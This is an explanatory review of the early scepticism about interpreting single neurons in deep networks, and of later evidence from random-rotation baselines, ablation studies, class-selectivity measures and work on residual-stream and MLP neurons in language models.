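# Early Doubts About Interpreting Single Neurons in Deep Networks

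## What does it mean to interpret a single neuron?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, and each neuron produces one number per input, its activation. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what each neuron responds to, by adjusting millions or billions of connection weights until the network's outputs are good. The finished network comes with no explanation of what its parts do, and the research field of interpretability tries to provide one. The most obvious way to start is to find out what makes a single neuron respond and then name it.

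Between 2013 and 2021, four papers argued that this starting point is misleading. Their arguments differ, and telling them apart requires some vocabulary.

### Neurons, directions and rotated axes

Suppose a layer has just two neurons, and a photograph of a dog produces 4 on neuron 1 and 3 on neuron 2. The pair (4, 3) is the layer's activation vector for that photograph. It is a point on a graph with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis. A photograph of a car might give (5, 0), and a photograph of a tree (0, 5). Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so their activation vectors are points in a space with one axis for each neuron.

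A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons. With a weight of 0.8 on neuron 1 and 0.6 on neuron 2, the dog scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, the car 4 and the tree 3. A single neuron is also a direction, with all the weight on one coordinate, so neuron 1 is (1, 0). In symbols, if φ(x) is the activation vector for input x, the score of x along a direction v is the inner product ⟨φ(x), v⟩, and neuron i is the direction eᵢ, which has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

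Another direction, with weights −0.6 and 0.8, is at right angles to that one. Together they form a new set of axes. Measuring the photographs along these axes is the same as turning the graph paper by about 37 degrees while the points stay put.

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Direction (0.8, 0.6) | Direction (−0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Car | 5 | 0 | 4 | −3 |
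| Tree | 0 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The rotation preserves all the distances between points, so dog and car are √10, or about 3.2, apart on either set of axes, and turning the paper back recovers the original numbers. But the values along each axis change. The car has the highest value on neuron 1 and the tree on neuron 2, while the dog, which is highest on neither neuron, is highest along the direction (0.8, 0.6). The meaning someone reads into a single axis therefore depends on which axes they use.

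A network's native basis is the set of axes defined by its individual neurons. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) explain why it matters whether these axes are arbitrary. If they are, studying single neurons recovers nothing that a random direction would not, but if they aren't, methods that look only at distances between points miss something real. A random rotation scrambles the axes while keeping all the information, so it is a natural control for any claim about neurons.

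### Naming a neuron after its top examples

The sceptics questioned a simple method of interpreting neurons. Researchers run a dataset through the network, record one neuron's activation on every input, and look for what the ten or fifty inputs with the highest activations have in common. If nearly all of them show dogs, researchers call the neuron a dog neuron.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, described interpreting a neuron as a search through held-out images for those that maximise, or nearly maximise, its activation ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩. They also identified the assumption behind this method, that neurons form a "distinguished basis" especially good for extracting meaning. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, note that one can also find out what drives a neuron by generating an artificial input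 that maximises its activation, instead of picking real inputs from a collection.

In one of the best-known early cases, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. They then searched for a neuron that could tell faces from other things. The best one did so with 81.7% accuracy on 37,000 test images, where always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%. Some of that margin could be luck, since this was the best neuron in a large network, at the best of twenty thresholds. But the best neuron in the same network before training reached only 67%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters reached 74%, which suggests that most of the margin was not luck. The images that activated the neuron most strongly were faces, and so was the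 input that numerical optimisation produced to maximise its activation. Other neurons picked out cat faces with about 75% accuracy and human bodies with about 77%.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied whole layers of neurons at once. Their network had learned to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without any object labels. For each neuron, crowd workers looked at the 60 image regions that activated it most strongly, typed in a common theme, and marked the images that did not fit. Around 60% of neurons in each layer got a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their images. Of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional stage, 15 responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different kind. Another 115 did not detect objects at all.

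Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. Such a network reads text one character at a time and carries a running state forward. One of its 4,096 units, the "sentiment neuron", tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier with access to all 4,096. Holding the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote also tended to make the reviews positive or negative. This is stronger evidence than a set of top examples because it covers every review in the test set, not just the extreme ones, and includes an intervention.

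Results like these caught on for understandable reasons. In each case, a concept that people have a word for had appeared in a single neuron of a network that had never received a label for it. Neurons are also already defined by the network, so researchers don't have to search an infinite space of directions for something to study. And a neuron with a name looks like something one might turn up or down to change what the network does. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) doubt the approach in *Selectivity considered harmful*, but they grant that its appeal is "extremely alluring" and observe that researchers often offer the selectivity of single units as an explanation of what a network is doing.

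### Removing a neuron

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly show what its activity correlates with, but not whether the rest of the network uses that activity. To test this, researchers use ablation. They fix the neuron's output at a constant, run the network again, and measure how much worse it performs.

The constant that replaces a neuron's activation matters a little. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tried both zero and each neuron's average activation. They found that the average did more damage, and used zero throughout. They also removed neurons cumulatively, in random order, and measured how accuracy fell.

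A large drop in performance after an ablation is informative, but a small one is harder to interpret. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and the next layer can work with either. Removing either one alone barely affects performance, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time will conclude that the signal is useless. Testing every combination of neurons would settle the question, but the number of combinations grows exponentially. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, describe the workarounds as approximations that can miss the right group. Leavitt and Morcos add that ablation removes a part from a network that was trained with it, so it cannot show whether the network needed to develop such a part in the first place.

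### Neurons with more than one meaning

Many neurons are hard to name because the inputs that activate them most fall into several unrelated groups. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins with a simpler case, a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and near zero otherwise. Changing that neuron's value pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. A polysemantic neuron is strongly active for two distinct concepts, and changing it affects behaviour connected with both.

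The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three features at 120 degrees to one another, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). No feature then has a neuron to itself. Neuron 1 goes up for the first feature and down for the other two, while neuron 2 goes up for the second and down for the third. The features interfere, since each registers faintly as the others, but this matters little if they seldom occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that showed superposition. When features were rarely active, a network with two dimensions represented five of them, arranged as a pentagon.

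It is still unclear whether superposition explains most polysemantic neurons in large models. Barez and colleagues point to 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appear even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Polysemanticity by itself also does not make neurons arbitrary. De Varda and colleagues argue that a neuron may respond to several things and still be more selective for some of them than a random mixture of all the neurons would be.

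Neuroscientists have also argued for decades about whether single neurons can be interpreted. Some cells have one evident function, such as those in the visual cortex tuned to edges at a particular angle, or those in the human medial temporal lobe that fire for one particular person across different kinds of presentation. Research on such cells, and the half-joking idea of a "grandmother neuron", inspired Le and colleagues. But in recordings from the frontal lobes of macaques, many cells show mixed selectivity, responding to several aspects of a task at once and changing their responses with the context. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) explicitly compare these cells to polysemantic neurons, and report that neuroscientists have often found the activity of individual cells insufficient for understanding what the whole system computes. De Varda and colleagues say the question is open for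 the brain too, and that the answer depends on the region and the task.

### Three places a neuron can sit

The word "neuron" covers several different things, and evidence about one need not carry over to another.

In a convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, a small filter slides across the picture and produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, with one number for each position. Morcos and colleagues treat the whole map as one unit. They measure its response by averaging over its positions, and they ablate all of it together.

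Transformers, the design behind today's language models, offer two more places to look for single units. A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each word or piece of a word. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it. The vector's entries are called residual-stream coordinates. Each layer also contains a feed-forward block, or MLP, which computes W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. Here h is the vector the block reads, W₁ expands h into a much longer list of numbers, σ is a non-linear function that acts on each of those numbers separately, and W₂ brings the result back to the original length. The MLP neurons are the entries of the long list after σ is applied.

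The choice of axes matters because of the function σ. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the photograph example, ReLU changes nothing on the native axes, where no number is negative. On the rotated axes, it would turn the car's −3 into 0, leaving the car and dog 1 apart instead of 3.2. MLP neurons and convolutional units both pass through such a function, so rotating their axes first can change what the network computes. Elhage and colleagues say that such layers have a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, though they may not.

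No such function acts on the residual stream coordinate by coordinate. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the consequence with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. If you apply any invertible transformation to these vectors and undo it in the weights that read them, the coordinates change but the model behaves identically. They say the same is true of the residual stream, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for privileged axes. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) does too, and uses "unit" or "dimension" for everything else. Sajjad and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly, for any single dimension of any component. Bolukbasi and colleagues also use it broadly, for the 768 coordinates of the final layer's output in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

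Researchers disagree somewhat about how far the architecture determines which axes are privileged. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical account of when separately trained networks should arrive at the same axes, concludes that transformers do have privileged axes, but only outside the residual stream. De Varda and colleagues mention that training might still create them in the residual stream, because Adam, a widely used training algorithm, scales the update to each weight separately, which could favour the native coordinates. Either way, a poor result for residual-stream coordinates is weak evidence against MLP neurons or feature maps.

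### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who calls a unit "the sentiment neuron" may be claiming that it is easier to interpret than a random direction in the same layer, that the network depends on it, or that its label also fits on text other than reviews. None of these claims implies the others. A neuron could be easy to interpret even though the network doesn't use it, or the network could depend on a neuron whose label fits only the dataset where it was found. The four sceptical papers can be grouped by which of these claims they question.

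- Neurons are easier to read than other directions: Szegedy and colleagues, at Google, New York University, the University of Montreal and Facebook, challenged this in 2013.
- Selective neurons, those that respond much more to one class of input than to the rest, matter to performance: Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind challenged this in 2018, and Leavitt and Morcos at Facebook AI Research did so again, by a different method, in 2020.
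- A label found on one dataset holds elsewhere: Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google Research challenged this in 2021.

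## Is a neuron easier to interpret than a random direction?

Szegedy and colleagues started from the usual search for a neuron's top images,

x′ = argmax over x ∈ I of ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩,

where I is the set of held-out images. They then replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and searched for

x′ = argmax over x ∈ I of ⟨φ(x), v⟩.

If neurons are especially meaningful axes, the top images along a random direction v should have much less in common than the top images for a neuron.

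In "Intriguing properties of neural networks", Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons looked no easier to interpret than random directions. They first tested a small convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The images that activated one neuron most strongly were zeros, fives and sixes, which they captioned as sensitivity to a "lower round stroke". The images that scored highest along one random direction were almost all fives, and they found a caption for those too. They repeated the test on AlexNet, a much larger network that classifies photographs, and again the images looked meaningful for both neurons and random directions. They concluded that semantic information lies in "the space, rather than the individual units".

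This is thin evidence for such a broad conclusion. The authors judged the rows by eye. They didn't count how many neurons or random directions gave coherent rows, and they had no raters who judged the rows without knowing which kind they were seeing. They also don't explain how they picked the rows on display, although they state that they chose the images in a later figure strictly at random. The captions are also flexible, because almost any ten twos share some stroke that a caption could name. The authors describe a neuron whose top images are nearly all twos as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and a random direction that also picks out twos as sensitive to a "lower left loop".

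Another reason to expect coherent rows from almost any direction is that the late layers of a trained classifier tend to place the activation vectors of similar images close together, in clumps. The image furthest along a random direction will usually belong to some clump, and the next furthest will often be its neighbours.

Readers remember the paper mostly for its other half, which introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images with changes too small to notice that make a network misclassify them. That half included tables of error rates, while the half about neurons had four figures and no numerical results.

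### Counting concept detectors

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) replaced judgement by eye with a score in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They assembled a dataset of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each convolutional unit, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. The positions above that threshold form a mask showing where in each image the unit is strongly active.

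They then compared the mask with the labelled regions for each concept using intersection over union, which is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover. A unit counts as a detector of a concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04 over the whole dataset. When several concepts qualify, the unit gets the label with the highest ratio. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

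The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If a unit's mask and a concept each cover 1,000 pixels, they need to share only 77. The score also depends on the vocabulary, since a unit that responds to something without a label in the dataset gets no credit. Still, in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, crowd workers voted that the automatic label fitted the unit's top image patches 71% of the time, against 91% for labels written by humans.

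This score makes the 2013 claim testable. If interpretability belongs to the space as a whole, rotating the axes should change which concepts are detected but not how many, whereas the number should fall if training lines concepts up with neurons. Zhou and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, applied a random rotation, and scored the 256 new axes the same way. The rotated axes detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. Partial rotations gave smaller drops, and the count also fell when they ran ten full rotations on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects.

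The size of the drop is less surprising given that a random direction in 256 dimensions spreads its weight over every unit, typically with 1/√256, or 1/16, on each. A lamp detector's signal therefore reaches any one rotated axis at around a sixteenth of its strength, mixed with signals from 255 other units. But the drop does rule out the possibility that this layer's original units were already arbitrary mixtures, because mixing them again would not have changed the count.

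The rotation had not damaged the layer, because replacing the next layer's weights W with WQᵀ, where Q is the rotation, restores the network's original behaviour exactly. Zhou and colleagues also checked whether training could find weights that compensate for the rotation. They froze the lower layers of a scene-recognition AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the top three layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one.

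So two networks can perform equally well even though the neurons of one are much easier to interpret. A network's neurons can also become harder to interpret without anyone rotating its axes. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, accuracy was 50.5% instead of about 50.0%, but the number of concept detectors fell considerably. They suspect that the rescaling lets a network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

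The random directions of 2013 could look meaningful because a row of ten top images shows only the highest values in a direction's range. A direction can pick out heads at those values and respond to many other things slightly below them. Zhou and colleagues found that for some concepts, such as heads, the top images along a rotated direction looked highly consistent, yet the direction scored lower over the whole dataset than the best single unit. That score uses the top 0.5% of positions, which covers much more of the range than ten images do. Szegedy and colleagues had themselves warned that inspecting top images does not explain behaviour on other inputs. Some rotated axes also passed the test outright, since the count fell by 80% and not to zero.

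The 2013 observation is therefore probably correct, but neurons may still be easier to interpret than random directions. Looking at the images that activate each one most strongly is too weak a test to tell them apart.

### Why training might favour neurons

Retraining could repair the rotated AlexNet because the rotation came after ReLU. Later weights could not in general have undone a rotation before it.

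Training with ReLU also favors putting features on their own neurons. Suppose a network must ignore faint evidence of fur but respond to strong evidence. A neuron that carries only the fur signal a can compute ReLU(a − 1), which stays at zero until a exceeds 1. A neuron that carries 0.8a + 0.6b, where b is evidence of wheels, cannot do this, because enough evidence of wheels will push it over the threshold even when there is no fur in the picture.

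In their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues drew an analogy to word embeddings, whose individual coordinates are unlikely to mean anything. But nothing like ReLU acts on those coordinates, so word embeddings are a poor guide to a network's hidden layers.

Superposition has the opposite effect. In the earlier example, three features share two neurons, at 120 degrees to one another. A later neuron can read the first feature by taking the inner product with (1, 0). The first feature alone gives 1, and either of the others alone gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, removing the interference. The network makes an error only when features occur together. When the first two do, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each feature reads as 0.5 instead of 1.

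Superposition would make neurons hard to interpret, but it wouldn't make random directions any easier. Under this hypothesis, each feature has a specific direction, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given feature's direction. Neurons could be much easier to interpret than random directions and still be far harder to interpret than the best directions available.

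If training favours certain axes, separately trained networks might arrive at similar ones. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) compared image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks' neurons matched each other better than rotated axes did, and the match got steadily worse as the rotation increased. Axes also agreed at above-chance levels across different architectures and training datasets. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to brains and found consistent axes between individuals, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. This agreement is hard to explain if the axes are arbitrary, though it doesn't prove that a person can interpret them.

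### Small differences in the residual stream

There is less reason to expect a neuron to be easier to interpret than a random direction in the residual stream of a language model, because no non-linear function acts on each coordinate separately. De Varda and colleagues tested the residual streams of 12 language models from six families, including GPT-2, LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen.

They ran 627 ordinary sentences through pairs of models and recorded each coordinate's activation on every sentence. For each coordinate in one model, they used a training portion of the sentences to find the coordinate in the other model with the strongest correlation, positive or negative. They then measured each pair's correlation on the held-out sentences and averaged over all the pairs. Finally, they rotated one model's axes at random and repeated the procedure.

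The average correlation was 0.27 with the native axes and 0.25 after a full rotation. The gap is small, but the correlation was higher with the native axes in all 12 pairs of models. The native axes also better predicted brain scans of people reading the same sentences. In one of the two brain experiments, the average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 after rotation.

These comparisons measure whether axes recur, not whether they mean anything to a person. De Varda and colleagues ran a test closer to the question of 2013. They looked for the single coordinate that best tracked a known linguistic property, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a made-up word has the right ending, or how pleasant people find a word. The native axes tracked every type of property better than random ones did, with correlations 0.018 to 0.054 higher. The advantage appeared in 9 to 12 of the 12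 models, depending on the property.

They also used optimisation to search for the best rotation. It did better than the native axes for every model on every target, usually by a wide margin. This advantage didn't depend on tuning a rotation to a single property, since one shared rotation, fitted to all 16 linguistic tasks at once, did about as well as separate ones. Its average correlations on held-out data were 0.58 to 0.78, depending on the type of property. Much better axes than the native ones therefore exist, though finding them required labelled examples of what to look for.

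The native axes' small advantage comes mostly from training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, using public snapshots from throughout training. At the start, native axes matched better between models than rotated ones by 0.003, which was not statistically significant. By the end, the gap was 0.014, and most of the growth came late in training.

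It isn't clear why this happens in the residual stream at all. The Adam training algorithm is one possible cause. De Varda and colleagues also suggest that a coordinate which receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons might respond to the same things as those neurons. They note that the native axes come much closer to the optimum in vision networks, and suggest that language may require a model to reuse the same coordinates for grammar, meaning and much else.

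The sceptics were nearly right about residual-stream coordinates. A single coordinate is easier to interpret than a random direction, but not by enough to make it a good place to look for a concept.

### MLP neurons compared with learned features

MLP neurons are a fairer test, since a non-linear function acts on each of them. Many researchers had nevertheless abandoned them for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger set of learned directions. The method assumes that the useful directions are not the neurons.

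In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on this preference, then set all but the highest-ranked to their average activation. If the preference remains, those top neurons are enough to produce it. They also removed only the top neurons to see whether the preference disappeared.

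Around 100 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb form, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. It took just as many sparse autoencoder features to do the same. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier studies favoured autoencoders partly because the studies measured the MLP's output, after the matrix W₂ has mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons themselves. Measuring the neurons directly made the necessary set about 100 times smaller. W₂ also reduces the number of dimensions, so it isn't a pure rotation, but the result is what one would expect if the non-linearity makes the neurons' own axes special.

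The rest of the improvement came from a better method of estimating influence. With the older method, neurons still needed somewhat larger sets than autoencoder features did, so the tie depends on which method is used.

A small set of neurons can still be hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method identified 257 influential neurons, and they chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, scaling the activations up or down changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. This is good evidence that some MLP neurons are readable, but the researchers chose the 23 by hand, so we can't infer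 much about the typical neuron. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete set is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

Cammarata made a much stronger claim in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the original example of superposition in an image network, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. The essay withdraws that interpretation, arguing that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from those neurons. It attributes the confusing neurons in the network's last layer to flaws in the architecture. When Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

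Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's range. When a pole seems to mix several jobs, they often turn out to be related. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", later detected "diy", and finally detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one tries to explain and on what counts as one job, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

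Some of the disagreement comes from judging a neuron by what activates it instead of by what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the subject is the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron's inputs suggest two unrelated meanings, but its effect on the output is the same. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

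Even if most MLP neurons can be interpreted one at a time, there may be many to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in a Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In a pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token if their error was allowed to rise by the same amount. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

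## Does a network depend on its selective neurons?

A neuron that responds almost only to dogs seems necessary for recognising dogs. Morcos and colleagues tested this intuition by scoring how selective each neuron was and measuring how much worse the network performed without that neuron.

They adapted their score, the class selectivity index, from neuroscience. For each class of image, they averaged the neuron's activation over all the test images in that class. They then computed

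selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max),

where μ_max is the average for the neuron's favourite class and μ_−max is its average over all the other classes. A neuron that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the neuron's average is the same for every class, and 1 if it responds to only one class.

A neuron can carry a lot of information about classes and still have a low selectivity index. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 4 for each animal class and 0 for each vehicle class. Five of the nine classes other than its preferred one are also animals, so μ_−max is 20/9, or about 2.2, and the index is only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They repeated their analyses with mutual information, which does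 capture information about several classes, and got similar results.

### Fragile networks and selective units

Morcos and colleagues first asked more broadly how much networks rely on any single direction. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels. Shuffling removes any pattern linking images to labels, so a network has to memorise each image's label. As the researchers removed units in random order, these networks lost accuracy on their training images much faster than normal networks did. Memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to remove something important.

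The pattern also held for networks with correct labels. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with varied training settings, robustness to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well two rankings agree.)

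Fragile networks therefore tend to generalise badly, but we can infer little from this about neurons in particular, because memorising networks were also more sensitive to random noise added to all units at once, which disturbs directions of every kind.

The researchers then removed units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted the damage. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

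Some units did matter more than others, and Morcos and colleagues point to the size of a unit's weights as a better predictor of its importance than its selectivity. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) supports this. Removing the top 10% of neurons by weight from two ResNets, a common design for image classifiers, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%, the level of guessing. Retraining for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, did not restore accuracy, though the networks did recover when the removed neurons came from any other weight range.

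Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units to understand networks "may be misleading". But they cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features. A unit that detects wheels could be highly selective for wheels without strongly favouring trucks over cars.

### Damage to individual classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

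Every class had the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the 365 class accuracies. Losing 23 points on one class and 15 on another lowers that average by 38/365, or about 0.1 points. Even a drop from 100% to zero on one class would lower it by only 0.27 points.

Many units behaved like the bed unit. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. Removing a more selective unit tended to do more damage to its worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues also used a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class would suffer most. On networks they had not used to fit the prediction, it was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for picking a class at random.

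With 365 classes, accuracy on at least one will probably fall somewhat by chance whatever is removed, so the largest drop needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random and removed one of the new directions instead of a unit. In both AlexNet and a ResNet, the largest drop for any class was greater when they removed a unit than when they removed a random direction. Overall accuracy barely differed between the two.

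Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. A unit's selectivity predicts fairly well how much the unit matters to a particular class, even though it is a poor predictor of how much the unit matters on average. The effect on particular classes is more informative for someone who wants to know what a unit does.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found a larger effect when they removed groups of units. For each class, they ranked the 512 units in a layer by how much removing each one hurt recognition of that class. The intact network could tell ski resorts from other places with 81.4% accuracy. Removing the top 20 units for ski resorts cut this to 53.5%, where guessing would get 50%, but accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept those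 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

The four most important units for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Trees and houses appear in many kinds of scene, so a unit that detects them may not favour any one class strongly. Bau and colleagues also found that the units that mattered to the most classes matched human concepts most closely. The class selectivity index can therefore give low scores to some of the most interpretable and useful units in a network.

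Researchers have found similar effects outside image recognition. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) reports that removing one unit hurt subject–verb agreement only for plural subjects, and removing another hurt it only for singular ones. Removing the second unit had no comparable effect on a mixed set of sentences, and its role became clear only with carefully constructed sentences. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz in an audio model affected the classification of those genres, while switching off random neurons had no effect.

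A small set of neurons can even matter to a network's overall performance. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports that switching off 28 neurons in a language model, about 0.006% of the total, reduced performance by 17.8%. These were neurons whose influence differed most between examples of a target task and random inputs. Switching off 28 random neurons, or 28 with high average influence, had almost no effect. This isn't a clean test of selectivity, because the researchers chose the neurons by their influence.

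### Redundant neurons

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed neurons cumulatively to allow for redundancy, starting with either the most or the least informative about the class. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, they had to remove about 250 neurons to stop the network from classifying images, even though 100 of those neurons were enough for full performance.

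When they ranked neurons across the whole network, they confirmed that selectivity and class information were poor guides to a neuron's importance. But when they ranked neurons within each layer of ReLU networks, removing the more selective or informative ones generally did more damage.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose two neurons in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points. Two neurons in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more selective neuron matters more in each layer, yet the rank correlation between selectivity and accuracy loss across all four neurons is −0.6. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. According to Amjad and colleagues, early neurons carry general features that later layers depend on, while late neurons are more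 selective but often redundant.

This doesn't fully explain the 2018 results, because Morcos and colleagues also checked the layers of their convolutional networks separately and found no positive relationship. Those networks used batch normalisation, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks that used it. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues later removed units cumulatively from the 50-layer network ResNet-50 (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, 2023). Removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random in the early and middle parts of the network, but more damage in the last part. So the importance of class-selective neurons seems to depend on how close they are to the output.

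Redundancy also makes it harder to tell how much the network depends on the sentiment neuron. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) trained classifiers on all of the language model's units, on all units except that neuron, and on that neuron alone. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on four collections of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
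|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron had little effect, so other units must also carry information about sentiment. On the Stanford reviews, a classifier using 100 randomly chosen units usually beat one using only the sentiment neuron. These results contradict Radford and colleagues' suggestion that this one unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment.

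Donnelly and Roegiest's results don't show that the language model itself could work without the sentiment neuron, however. They deleted the neuron from the input to a classifier and then retrained the classifier, which could learn to use other units instead. They did not remove it from the language model while the model was generating text, where Radford and colleagues had found it to have an effect. It is still remarkable that one unit out of 4,096 does nearly as well as 100 others.

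*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports a similar concentration in a newer language model. The study ranked the MLP neurons in each layer by their contribution to an emotion and switched off the highest-ranked ones. Most of the drop in the emotion score came from the first two to four neurons per layer, and switching off as many as 128 added little. However, the score measures how far the residual stream points along an emotion's direction, not how emotional the model's text is.

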